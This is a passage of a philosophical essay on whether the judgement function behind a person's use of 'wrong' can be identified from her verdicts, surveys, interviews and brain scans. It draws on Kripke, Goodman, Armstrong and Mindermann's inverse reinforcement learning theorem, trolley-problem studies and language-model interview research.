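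Other philosophers think that meaning something by a word is a basic fact, which we can't explain in terms of behaviour, dispositions or anything else that doesn't already involve meaning. Kripke called this approach desperate. If it is correct, there may be a fact that Ana means M, but an investigator couldn't derive it from a list of her verdicts alone. He would have to start by understanding her, as one speaker understands another.

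### Simplicity and grue

Lewis thought that the naive answer to Kripke was correct. Adding means continuing in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding does not, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". M* is worse than M for the same reason, since it consists of M below 1,000 lives or L above. This applies his idea of reference magnets to rules, and it again leaves the choice between L and M open.

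One objection to Lewis is that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis about their past usage is simplest. This is a fair objection to a theory of how Ana knows her own meaning, but it doesn't affect an investigator, who has to infer what she means. He faces a different problem, because which hypothesis is simplest depends on the words he starts with.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with grue, the colour in Williams's emerald example. "Grue" applies to green things first observed before a certain date and blue things first observed after it. Its mirror image, "bleen", applies to blue things first observed before the date and green things first observed after it. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but we might prefer "green" because "grue" has a more complicated definition. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would instead find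 "green" more complicated, because she would have to define it as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen if first observed after it".

The same reversal works for judgement functions. Let L* return L's verdict when fewer than 1,000 lives are at stake and M's verdict otherwise. If our basic terms are L and M, we need a clause about the number of lives to define M* but not to define M. If our basic terms are L* and M*, we need that clause to define M, which returns M*'s verdict below 1,000 lives and L*'s verdict otherwise. Simplicity counts against M* only if we have already decided that killing as a means is a basic feature of acts and that M*'s property isn't. Most people would accept that decision, but it is another restriction on which functions are eligible, and we can't get it from Ana's record.

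Goodman's problem also differs from Kripke's. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, and an investigator faces that problem when he wonders what Ana will say next. He could solve it by asking her about every case. Kripke's sceptic grants that we know everything Ana would say and asks what makes some of those answers correct.

### When the verdicts may be wrong

Suppose Ana has judged all 32 kinds of act and we know that at most three of her verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. Then 5,489 functions fit, more than the 4,096 that fitted 20 error-free verdicts. If we set no limit on her mistakes, all 4.3 billion fit. So the investigator needs an error model, and ideally he could learn that from the verdicts too.

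Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the corresponding task for preferences is impossible without further assumptions. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to work out what a person wants by observing what she does. They use three notions:

- a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation;
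- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it;
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, bias and confusion.

A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has her whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

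Suppose, for example, that a man smokes every evening. He may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to stop and be weak-willed. The theorem also allows some absurd explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that work for any policy:

- He wants nothing at all. His reward function is 0 everywhere, and his planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
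- He wants only to do exactly what he does. His reward function R_π is 1 for the action that π specifies and 0 for every other action, and his planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He wants only to avoid doing what he does. His reward function is −R_π, and his planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest pair that fits a person takes 10,000 bits, and that the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" takes another 50. We can then generate her policy with 10,050 bits. If building one of the absurd pairs from the policy takes 50 more, that pair needs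 at most 10,100 bits. So the absurd pairs are never much more complex than the simplest one. This holds for any programming language that can express these instructions briefly, and for at least some complexity measures that also count running time.

We can also take any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour, negate the reward function, and have the planner undo the negation before doing anything else. The new pair fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it attributes the opposite wants to the agent.

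Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

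These considerations show that a reasonable pair is complex, but they don't quite show that it is more complex than the policy, which already reflects the effects of every bias. If people pursue goals imperfectly, describing the goals and the imperfections might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Occam's razor would then favour the reasonable pair over the three absurd ones, perhaps strongly, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the usual simplicity prior. It would count less against the reversed pair, which may be only a few bits longer, or even shorter in a different programming language.

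### Does the theorem apply to "wrong"?

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss preferences and behaviour, not moral verdicts, so applying their theorem to judgement functions needs a separate check. Let V be the list of verdicts Ana would give on every act, in every condition in which she might judge it, such as tired or rested. Let F be the judgement function she is trying to apply, and let E be an error model, which takes a function and returns a list like V. A pair (F, E) fits Ana if E(F) = V.

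The theorem itself carries over. Whatever F is, some error model fits, namely the one that ignores F and returns V. Suppose Ana condemns the murder for an inheritance and the surgeon, but not the trolley or the killing that saves a million. All of the following pairs fit:

| The function she is trying to apply | How her verdicts depart from it |
|---|---|
| M* | They don't. |
| M | Huge numbers overwhelm her, so she clears the killing that saves a million. |
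| L | Surgery disgusts her, so she condemns the surgeon. |
| "Not wrong" for every act | She ignores the function and condemns some acts out of habit. |
| The reverse of M* | She always says the opposite of what the function returns. |

The absurd pairs carry over less neatly to moral judgement. A reward function on which someone wants only to do whatever she does is contrived, whereas the claim that Ana is always right about what is wrong is a recognisable, if implausible, view. On that view, she resembles Yudkowsky's second calculator. The view may also fail to fit her record. If Ana condemns the surgeon when she is tired and clears him when she is rested, no judgement function returns both verdicts, because the judge's tiredness is not one of its inputs. So she is neither always right nor always wrong on any pair.

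Two of the constructions still work. One pairs the function that condemns nothing with an error model that returns V regardless of its input. This pair always fits and is about as simple as any other pair that fits. The other construction reverses F and has the error model reverse it back, which fits exactly as well as the original pair. So simplicity doesn't reliably distinguish Ana's function from one that reverses all its verdicts.

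Ana's comments on her own verdicts do not solve the problem, because we could add them all to V and the theorem would apply to the longer list. This includes comments that appear to be about F, such as her saying on reflection that she was mistaken about the surgeon. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's assessments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

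Ana's blame is more useful. If the reversed pair were correct, she would blame people only for acts that her own standard permits. Williams would reject that pair because it makes her blame unreasonable. Rejecting it seems right, but doing so relies on an assumption about what sensible people are like. The theorem shows only that we need some assumption of this kind.

The theorem also covers only what can be inferred from behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his hand is better. The two aims are exact opposites here, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she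 calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

### How much can a record narrow the field?

Later work mostly takes the error model as given and examines how far the data can then narrow the hypotheses. If the data exclude some hypotheses but leave more than one, the answer is partially identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this problem that economists have studied since the 1990s. The unknowns are a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and how much she discounts the future. With only two situations and two possible actions, there are 11 unknown numbers, and observing her behaviour gives us two, one choice probability for each situation. If we already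 know her beliefs and how she makes choices, observing her in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant. But if we don't know how she makes choices, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies however many environments we observe.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three models of behaviour that researchers most often use. One assumes that people always choose the best action, and the other two assume only that people are more likely to choose better actions. Under each model, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. This is harmless if one uses the inferred function only in the environment where one learned it, but the functions that fit can lead to very different behaviour in a new environment. Similarly, L, M and M* all predict Ana's verdicts on everyday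 murders, so an investigator who only wanted to predict those verdicts could use any of them.

Skalse and Abate also show that the noisy models are robust to some kinds of error but not others. If the investigator is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect what happens next, the inferred reward function may be badly wrong. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible difference between two reward functions, they show that one can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about either. This is a worst-case result about rewards that accumulate over time, so it doesn't transfer directly to verdicts about single acts.

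Something similar could happen with verdicts. Suppose Ana accepts killing one person as a means if it saves at least a million people, and condemns it if it saves fewer. If she grasps large numbers accurately, she is applying a threshold of a million. But if *n* lives feel to her like *n*^0.9 lives, a million feel like about 251,000, so she is trying to apply a threshold of 251,000 and errs about every case between that and a million. Changing the exponent from 1 to 0.9 lowers the threshold by about three-quarters.

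*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) explains why collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose Ana's everyday verdicts would be the same whether she judges by M or by M*, and a procedure has only those verdicts to select between the two. If it outputs "M" 70% of the time, it does so whichever function she has, so it is right at most 30% of the time when the function is M*. Whatever the percentage, the procedure is right at most half the time for at least one of the two functions, and adding more everyday verdicts doesn't change this. Asking her about a case involving a million lives could help, if her answer is reliable.

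An investigator can also intervene, but whether that helps depends on the type of error. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people whose biases affect how they respond to an AI system. When the bias depends on what a person believes, as confirmation bias does, the system can reveal it by temporarily changing the rewards. When the bias is constant, it may never be possible to tell from people's actions who has it, and interventions can fail too. If Ana condemns the surgeon because she thinks transplants nearly always fail, we can correct her belief and see whether her verdict changes. If she has a disgust at surgery that no information affects, this test will not distinguish it from a commitment to M.

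### Assumptions that would settle it

Several kinds of assumption would reduce the number of candidates, in some cases to one.

| Assumption | How it helps | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness depends on a few features from a known list. | Sixteen verdicts do the work of 32 in the example above. | The list leaves out a feature that matters. |
| Ana's errors are rare and independent of one another. | The majority of her repeated answers is probably right. | She has the same bias every time, or repeats an answer she remembers. |
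| She is right under certain conditions, such as being informed and rested. | Verdicts given under those conditions fix the function for those cases. | Informed and rested people can share a prejudice. |
| She is right when she says that an earlier verdict was a mistake. | Her corrections show which verdicts to discard. | She may be explaining away a verdict that was correct. |
| Other people have the same function but make different errors. | Errors show up as disagreements. | The disagreements come from different functions. |
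| Her verdicts come from a known process in her brain. | This excludes pairs that give the same verdicts by another route. | The process may not represent what the investigator thinks it does. |

Assuming that errors are independent can help a lot. If Ana errs 10% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of her five answers to the same question will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the assumption helps only with random slips, and the difficult errors are systematic.

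Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour are normative, and that we can't learn them from observation alone. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. This agreement is probably enough for ordinary purposes. For example, nearly everyone would discount a verdict Ana gave when drunk. But people are less likely to agree about whether she corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct verdict when she reflected on the surgeon.

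## What can interviews and surveys show?

An interviewer has to decide which of Ana's answers to count before he knows which function she is applying. If he discarded every answer that conflicts with M, the rest would fit M. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed choosing both the judges and their judgements by standards that mention no moral principle.

Rawls's competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the ordinary facts about the world. She will reconsider an opinion when she hears new reasons, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as though they were hers. Her opinions about particular cases don't count for or against her competence. Rawls wants to cite the agreement of competent judges as evidence for a principle, and he couldn't do that if accepting the principle were part of being competent.

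Even competent judges sometimes judge poorly, so Rawls uses only their considered judgements, which have to meet seven conditions. Ana's verdicts on the surgeon do badly on several of them.

| Condition on the judgement | Ana and the surgeon |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear from giving it. | Met |
| She has nothing to gain from it. | Met |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one. | Not met, since the case is invented |
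| She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a hearing. | Doubtful, since she has only a short story to go on |
| She feels certain of it. | Perhaps true of her recoil |
| Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times. | Not met, since she reverses herself and other people disagree |
| She did not reach it by consciously applying a principle. | True of her recoil, false of her later verdict if she got there by counting deaths |

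The last condition has the odd result that Ana's recoil comes closer to being a considered judgement than the verdict she reached by considering the matter. Rawls included the condition because a judgement derived from a principle can't be an independent test of that principle.

The filter would remove many slips, but it would also remove the cases an investigator most needs. Killing a relative for an inheritance passes the filter, and L, M and M* agree about it. Organ harvesting and killing one person to save a million are removed because they are hypothetical and people disagree about them. To separate the three functions, an interviewer has to relax the third and sixth conditions, and can then no longer rely on the familiarity and agreement that were supposed to make the judgements trustworthy.

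Rawls next looks for an explication, which is a set of principles that would lead a competent person who deliberately applied them to the same verdicts that competent judges reach without them. He sometimes lets a principle overrule a judgement. People often blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed, then withdraw the blame when someone points out that it breaks a rule they accept. In such cases, he would also like to find a false belief or a bias that explains the original verdict. But he says that an explication is neither an analysis of what moral words mean nor a theory of what causes the judgements. So even a perfect explication of Ana's verdicts would need a theory of reference-fixing, such as Jackson's, to connect it with the word "wrong".

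### Competence and performance

Linguists face a similar problem with slips. Most English speakers reject "The patient the surgeon the nurse knew killed was healthy", although it follows the same rules as "The patient the surgeon killed was healthy". Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on a given occasion. The longer sentence overloads her memory, so a linguist can attribute her rejection of it to performance.

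John Mikhail, in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), develops Rawls's suggestion that moral judgement works in this way. On his theory, people who hear about an act unconsciously sort its parts into means, ends and side effects, and then apply rules to them, such as a rule against intentional battery. They need not be able to state these rules, just as most English speakers can't state the rules of English. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mikhail holds that considered judgements reflect competence, while factors outside the moral system may distort other judgements. This turns Rawls's procedure into a causal theory, which Rawls had said it was not.

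The grammatical case is convincing because we have independent evidence that memory is limited. Some moral cases are similar. *The (Un)reliability of Moral Judgments* describes an experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt (2005) made people feel disgust while they read about Dan, a student who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of them judged him morally suspect, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". The experimenters had produced the disgust by hypnosis, and it had nothing to do with Dan, so we can call the verdict a slip whatever we think of L and M. (Such slips may be uncommon. In 2015 Landy and Goodwin combined many experiments on incidental disgust and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results.)

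Ana's disgust at the surgeon is harder to classify because the surgeon's act caused it, so it may be part of her competence. Thomas Nagel objected to the analogy more broadly, arguing that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. Mikhail replies that native speakers can also agree in a performance error. That is true of the sentence about the nurse, but a slaveholding society might have been fully competent in a mistaken morality, whereas English itself cannot be mistaken.

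### Verdicts without matching reasons

Asking Ana what her principle is might avoid all this, if she can answer. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people can. About 5,000 visitors to a website each judged three dilemmas and one control case. They came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Four of the study's dilemmas involved a train that would kill five people unless someone acted.

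| Agent and act | Judged it permissible | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a side track, where it kills one man | 89% | not wrong | not wrong |
| Frank pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train | 11% | not wrong | wrong |
| Ned turns the train onto a loop, where a man's body stops it | 56% | not wrong | wrong |
| Oscar turns the train onto a loop, where a heavy object stops it but a man in front of the object dies | 72% | not wrong | not wrong |

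Denise and Frank differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim, for example, and exposes him to a new danger, while Denise redirects an existing one. The researchers designed Ned's and Oscar's cases to differ only in whether the harm to the one man is the means of saving the five or a side effect. They counted only the first dilemma each person saw, so different people judged the two cases.

The gap between Ned and Oscar is good evidence that some people's verdicts depend on this distinction, but poor evidence that most people judge by M. If everyone applied M without error, nobody would accept Ned's act, yet 56% of participants accepted it, and 72% accepted Oscar's. Apart from sampling error, these percentages imply that at least 16% of people would accept Oscar's act and reject Ned's. At most 44% would, because only 44% reject Ned's act.

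Hauser and colleagues also divided their participants by sex, age, education, religion and so on. In every group large enough to test, more people accepted Denise's act than Frank's, and more accepted Oscar's than Ned's. They conclude that the groups share principles. But the same result would appear if every group contained some people who judge by L and some who judge by M, so agreement between groups doesn't show that individuals agree.

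Next the researchers examined how 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's justified the difference. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. They judged the other 330 leniently, accepting any in which the person named a factual difference between the cases and said that it mattered. Only 30% met this standard. The rest said things like "It was a gut feeling", or defended one verdict by the number of lives saved and the other by the principle that killing is wrong, without reconciling the two. People who had read some moral philosophy did a little better, at 41% against 27% for those who had not.

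The numbers for Ned and Oscar are much smaller. After an average of 20 weeks, Hauser and colleagues wrote again to people who had judged one of the two cases as M does and asked them about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. Only 23 of those 68 gave a justification the researchers could use, and 20 of the 23 were insufficient.

People can state some principles better than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, used 32 scenarios to compare three principles: that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. Participants generally cited the act and contact principles to explain their verdicts, but not the means principle, which is the one that matters for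 M. If Ana says that the surgeon did wrong because he cut someone open, the contact principle may explain her verdict, or she may have given the closest reason she could put into words.

It is still worth asking people for their reasons, because the answers that Hauser and colleagues set aside are useful. Some participants thought that a man's body couldn't stop a train. If someone believes this, she thinks pushing him would kill six people instead of five, which is as wrong under L as under M. We therefore can't tell from her verdict on Frank which of the two she applies. As with Ana's belief about transplants, an interviewer can correct the mistake and ask again.

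### What order effects imply

Only 5.8% of the people who saw Ned's and Oscar's cases in a single session judged them differently. The answers to the first dilemma imply that at least 16% would do so if they judged each case separately. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people repeated their answers because they saw two such similar stories in a row. An interviewer who asks about the cases together may therefore miss a distinction that Ana usually makes.

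One might expect experts to be steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, in varying order. One pair consisted of Switch, which is Denise's case with a bystander, and Push, which is Frank's. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments*, gives the percentages who rated the two acts as equally good or bad:

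| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, but those who consider Switch first seldom become more lenient about Push.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a later experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect among 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each story, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much. It also had as much effect on philosophers who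 claimed expertise on trolley problems, and on those who said they already had a stable opinion before the experiment. Overall, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a 2021 post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

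Like the judge's tiredness, the story Ana read a minute ago is not an input to a judgement function. So if she would call Switch wrong after reading Push but not otherwise, no judgement function returns both answers. We can infer from the difference between 24% and 45% that, for at least 21% of the participants, the order affected whether they rated the two acts equally. The other 79% may not have been applying a function either, because one experiment can't reveal everything that would change their minds.

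The order might make a difference because people learn from the first story. Push could remind them that the man on the side track is a person too, which would be a good reason to rethink Switch. But 77% of the philosophers already knew the whole family of trolley cases, so they should have had little to learn. *A Linguistic Analogy* points out that order effects aren't predicted by Mikhail's theory, according to which people identify the structure of an act correctly and apply their principles consistently. He can attribute the effects to performance, but he would then have to say which order brings out a person's competence, and the experiments don't settle that.

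The order effects are compatible with Ana's having a single function that the first story sometimes interferes with. She might also have no settled standard for Switch and make one up from whatever is on her mind. An interviewer could try to tell which by showing people the answers they would give under each order and asking which one they stand by. If nearly everyone stands by the same answer whichever story came first, it is reasonable to treat the other as a slip. If their final answers also depend on the order, there may be no function to find, at least for Switch.

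The closest thing to such a test concerns general principles. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. This seemed to count against the hope that reflection would settle the matter. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62% respectively, a difference that runs the other way and could easily be chance.

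The instability is also limited. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. People who waver about Switch may still have a firm standard for Push, and presumably for murdering a relative. In that case, several candidate functions would fit all of Ana's firm judgements, and nothing about her would determine which one her "wrong" refers to.

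### How far do people differ?

The largest survey of moral choices is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. They generally preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan and Saudi Arabia.

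Nobody asked people in those countries whether either choice was wrong, so their answers don't show that they have a different judgement function. A visitor who spares the child may think that sparing the old man would have been permissible too. The game also forced a choice. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, most of them wanted it to ignore characteristics such as age and sex. Some of the variation may therefore be in how people choose when their moral standards don't favour either option. In a second survey, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about trolley cases like Denise's, Ned's and Frank's, which are closer to our question. In every country Denise's kind of act had the most support and Frank's the least, though the levels of support varied a good deal.

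*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) reports a study of 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard about harmful acts, such as taking someone's bag, done either on purpose or by accident. People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate acts much more harshly than the accidental ones. On the island of Yasawa in Fiji, the agent's intention made little difference to people's judgements.

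A community that ignored intentions couldn't be applying M, which depends on whether a death was part of the agent's plan. So this looks like a difference in the function itself. But Yasawans also have a norm against speculating about what others are thinking. McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawans who were first led to think about people's thoughts judged failed attempts to do harm more harshly than accidents, reversing their usual pattern. Perhaps their function takes intentions into account, and the norm usually keeps it from receiving that information. Or perhaps the norm is part of their morality, and the experiment led them to set it aside temporarily. As with order effects, we would need to know which answer they stand by.

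Psychopaths are the other group that people often suspect of having a different function, or none. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, asked 109 prisoners to sort misdeeds into those that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them and those that are wrong only because of a rule. They told the prisoners in advance how many belonged in each category, so the prisoners could not make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the misdeeds.

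This counts against the idea that psychopaths are mistaken about what other people call wrong. It is weaker evidence about their own standards, because a prisoner could sort the list correctly by knowing what most people condemn, as an atheist can know what the Church forbids. If psychopaths do it that way, they may differ from other people in the practical role of the judgement rather than in the function, in factual beliefs or in error. On Björnsson and McPherson's account, it might then be unclear whether psychopaths' verdicts are judgements of wrongness.

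### Do speakers think there is a common standard?

When Ana and a Yasawan disagree about an accident, each might think the other is mistaken, or might accept that the standards for "wrong" differ from place to place. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked people whether various statements were true and then told them that somebody else disagreed. Participants could say that one of the two must be mistaken, or that neither had to be. They treated moral statements almost like factual ones, and quite differently from matters of taste. But while most thought there was a correct answer about robbery or firing into a crowd, far fewer thought so about abortion or assisted dying.

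Someone who says that neither side has to be mistaken about abortion may only mean that nobody can prove who is right. In *Anti-realist pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) tried to prevent such misunderstandings by explaining the options carefully and checking that participants understood them. Most participants then denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant ones in their culture. If they were right about how they use "wrong", the word might work much as it does in the theory that Chappell attributed to Yudkowsky, except that its meaning would also depend on the speaker's society.

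Lance Bush (2023), in *Schrödinger's Categories*, doubts that most people have any definite view for a survey to uncover. When he asked participants to explain the standard questions in their own words, many interpreted them in ways the researchers hadn't intended. He thinks ordinary moral talk never requires people to decide whether there is one standard, and that surveys partly create the answers they record. This seems the best explanation of why careful studies with slightly different wording get such different results. If Bush is right, speakers' opinions about the reference of "wrong" can't settle whether it refers to a common function or a personal one. They might not settle it even if he is mistaken, since people can be wrong about what fixes the reference of a word they use perfectly well.

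### Interviews by language models

It takes a long conversation to find out what someone believes about the facts of a case, how she reacts to variations, and which of her answers she would withdraw. Language models have made it easier to hold many such conversations. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had a model interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A second model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer a standard social survey, and it matched about 69% of the answers. Participants matched only about 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers report a normalised accuracy of 0.85 (0.69 divided by 0.81). Predictions based only on a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure, so the interviews improved the predictions,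 but the model could achieve most of that accuracy without them.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) applies this method to decisions. A model interviews each participant in three stages, and the participant then answers 25 questions about dilemmas and fills in personality inventories. Another model tries to predict all these answers from different parts of the transcript. The study compares these predictions with two baselines that use no interview, and checks both the transcripts and the predictor's reasoning to find where the necessary information was lost. Its subtitle gives the conclusion that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". The same problem could arise with Ana. After an hour of talk about her work and family, a model might know that she is warm and conscientious but not whether she judges by L, since people who judge by L can have those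 traits too.

The baselines are essential when predicting moral verdicts. A program that always answered "permissible", without using any information about individuals, would have matched the verdicts of 89% of Hauser's participants on Denise but only 56% on Ned. A predictor can therefore have high average accuracy because nearly everyone agrees on most of the questions, while doing little better than guessing on the few that separate L from M.

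The interviewer may also change what it is trying to measure. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 300 Americans judged a set of moral dilemmas. Some discussed each dilemma with a model programmed to reason from duties, some with one programmed to reason from consequences, and the rest judged alone. The conversations shifted people's moral inclinations, and the study also examined effects on their views about public policy. A neutral interviewer would presumably have less influence. But if reading about Push can change what a professor of ethics thinks about Switch, a well-meant follow-up question about how many lives were at stake might also change Ana's judgement.

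Researchers also use models to analyse what people say, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives one reason for concern. It compares how people and models judged 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all the values in their justifications. The figure for people was 35.2%. The comparison covers the models' own reasons, not their summaries of other people's, but a model that relies so heavily on a few values might easily put an unusual reason of Ana's in a familiar category.

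### Why a good prediction doesn't identify the function

Studies of this kind often measure success by correlation, which indicates whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between a model's moral ratings and people's average ratings of 464 scenarios. Grizzard and colleagues (2025) replied in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* that correlation alone is not enough to assess agreement.

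Suppose Ana rates the badness of five acts as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and calls an act wrong if she rates it 4 or higher. A predictor rates the same acts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is perfect, but Ana thinks two of the acts are wrong, while the predictor's ratings imply that four are. Averages hide even more. If half the population rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 7, a model that answers 4 matches the average exactly but doesn't match any person's rating.

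Counting matching verdicts avoids these problems but still has others. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had models answer a survey about behaviour at work as though they were members of the German public. They report that models can judge as people do while attributing different motives to the agent. M's verdict depends on what the agent was trying to do, so a predictor that gets the motive wrong may agree with Ana about the cases in the survey but fail on a new case where the motive changes the verdict.

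Testing the predictor on unfamiliar cases is a good remedy if L and M differ on those cases. Suppose Ana applies M without error, and L and M differ on only five of 100 new cases. A predictor that applies L will still get 95% of her judgements right, but it will get none right if L and M differ on all 100.

Even a perfect score on well-chosen cases doesn't show that a predictor has separated Ana's morality from her mistakes, because it has to match both to get that score. Suppose that she tries to apply M to 100 cases but condemns ten harmless acts because they involve blood. A predictor that applies M matches 90% of her verdicts, while one that has also learned about the blood matches all of them. The second is the better model of Ana by the usual standard, and it does predict her next verdicts better, but it doesn't distinguish her squeamishness from her morality. To tell them apart, the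 interviewer needs other evidence, such as Ana withdrawing the ten verdicts once she notices what they have in common, or signs that the same squeamishness makes her look away from a nosebleed.

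## What can brain data add?

Ana may condemn the surgeon because she applies a rule against killing as a means or because blood upsets her, and her answers may fit both explanations. Her answers are only outputs, and two machines with the same outputs can work quite differently inside. An investigator might therefore hope to choose between functions that fit her answers by studying the process that produces them. *The Meaning of Right* similarly advises anyone puzzled about rightness to ask how their brain labels things "right". Yudkowsky adds that this question differs from the original question about rightness because it is purely a matter of fact about cognition.

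Brain data could help show which of L, M and M* someone is applying, because each needs different information. To apply L, a brain has to estimate how many people will die if the agent acts and how many if she does something else. To apply M, it has to represent the agent's plan and whether the death is a step in it. If Ana's verdict on the surgeon didn't depend on any information about his plan, she couldn't be applying M, even if her answers matched M's. To apply M*, a brain also has to respond to whether 1,000 lives are at stake. If nothing in Ana's brain does this, she isn't applying M*, even if nobody has ever asked her about a case that large.

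Existing findings are much less specific. They show where brain activity rises when people make moral judgements, what information that activity carries, and how those judgements change when an experimenter disrupts it.

### Where activity rises

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. It divides the brain into blocks called voxels, often about three millimetres across.

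In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues scanned 38 people as they read short stories about harm, dishonesty, sexual disgust and morally neutral matters, 14 of each kind. After each story, participants pressed a button for "wrong" or "not wrong". The researchers had picked moral stories that 30% to 70% of pilot participants condemned, so that both answers would be common.

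Parkinson and colleagues first compared the acts that participants judged wrong with the neutral stories. Harmful acts went with more activity in areas associated with understanding actions, dishonest acts in areas associated with thinking about other people's minds, and disgusting acts in areas associated with emotion. Only one area responded to all three, a patch of less than a cubic centimetre in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants judged *not* wrong. The researchers suggest that it may be involved in thinking about other people or in processing ambiguity, since the moral stories, unlike the neutral ones, were deliberately ambiguous.

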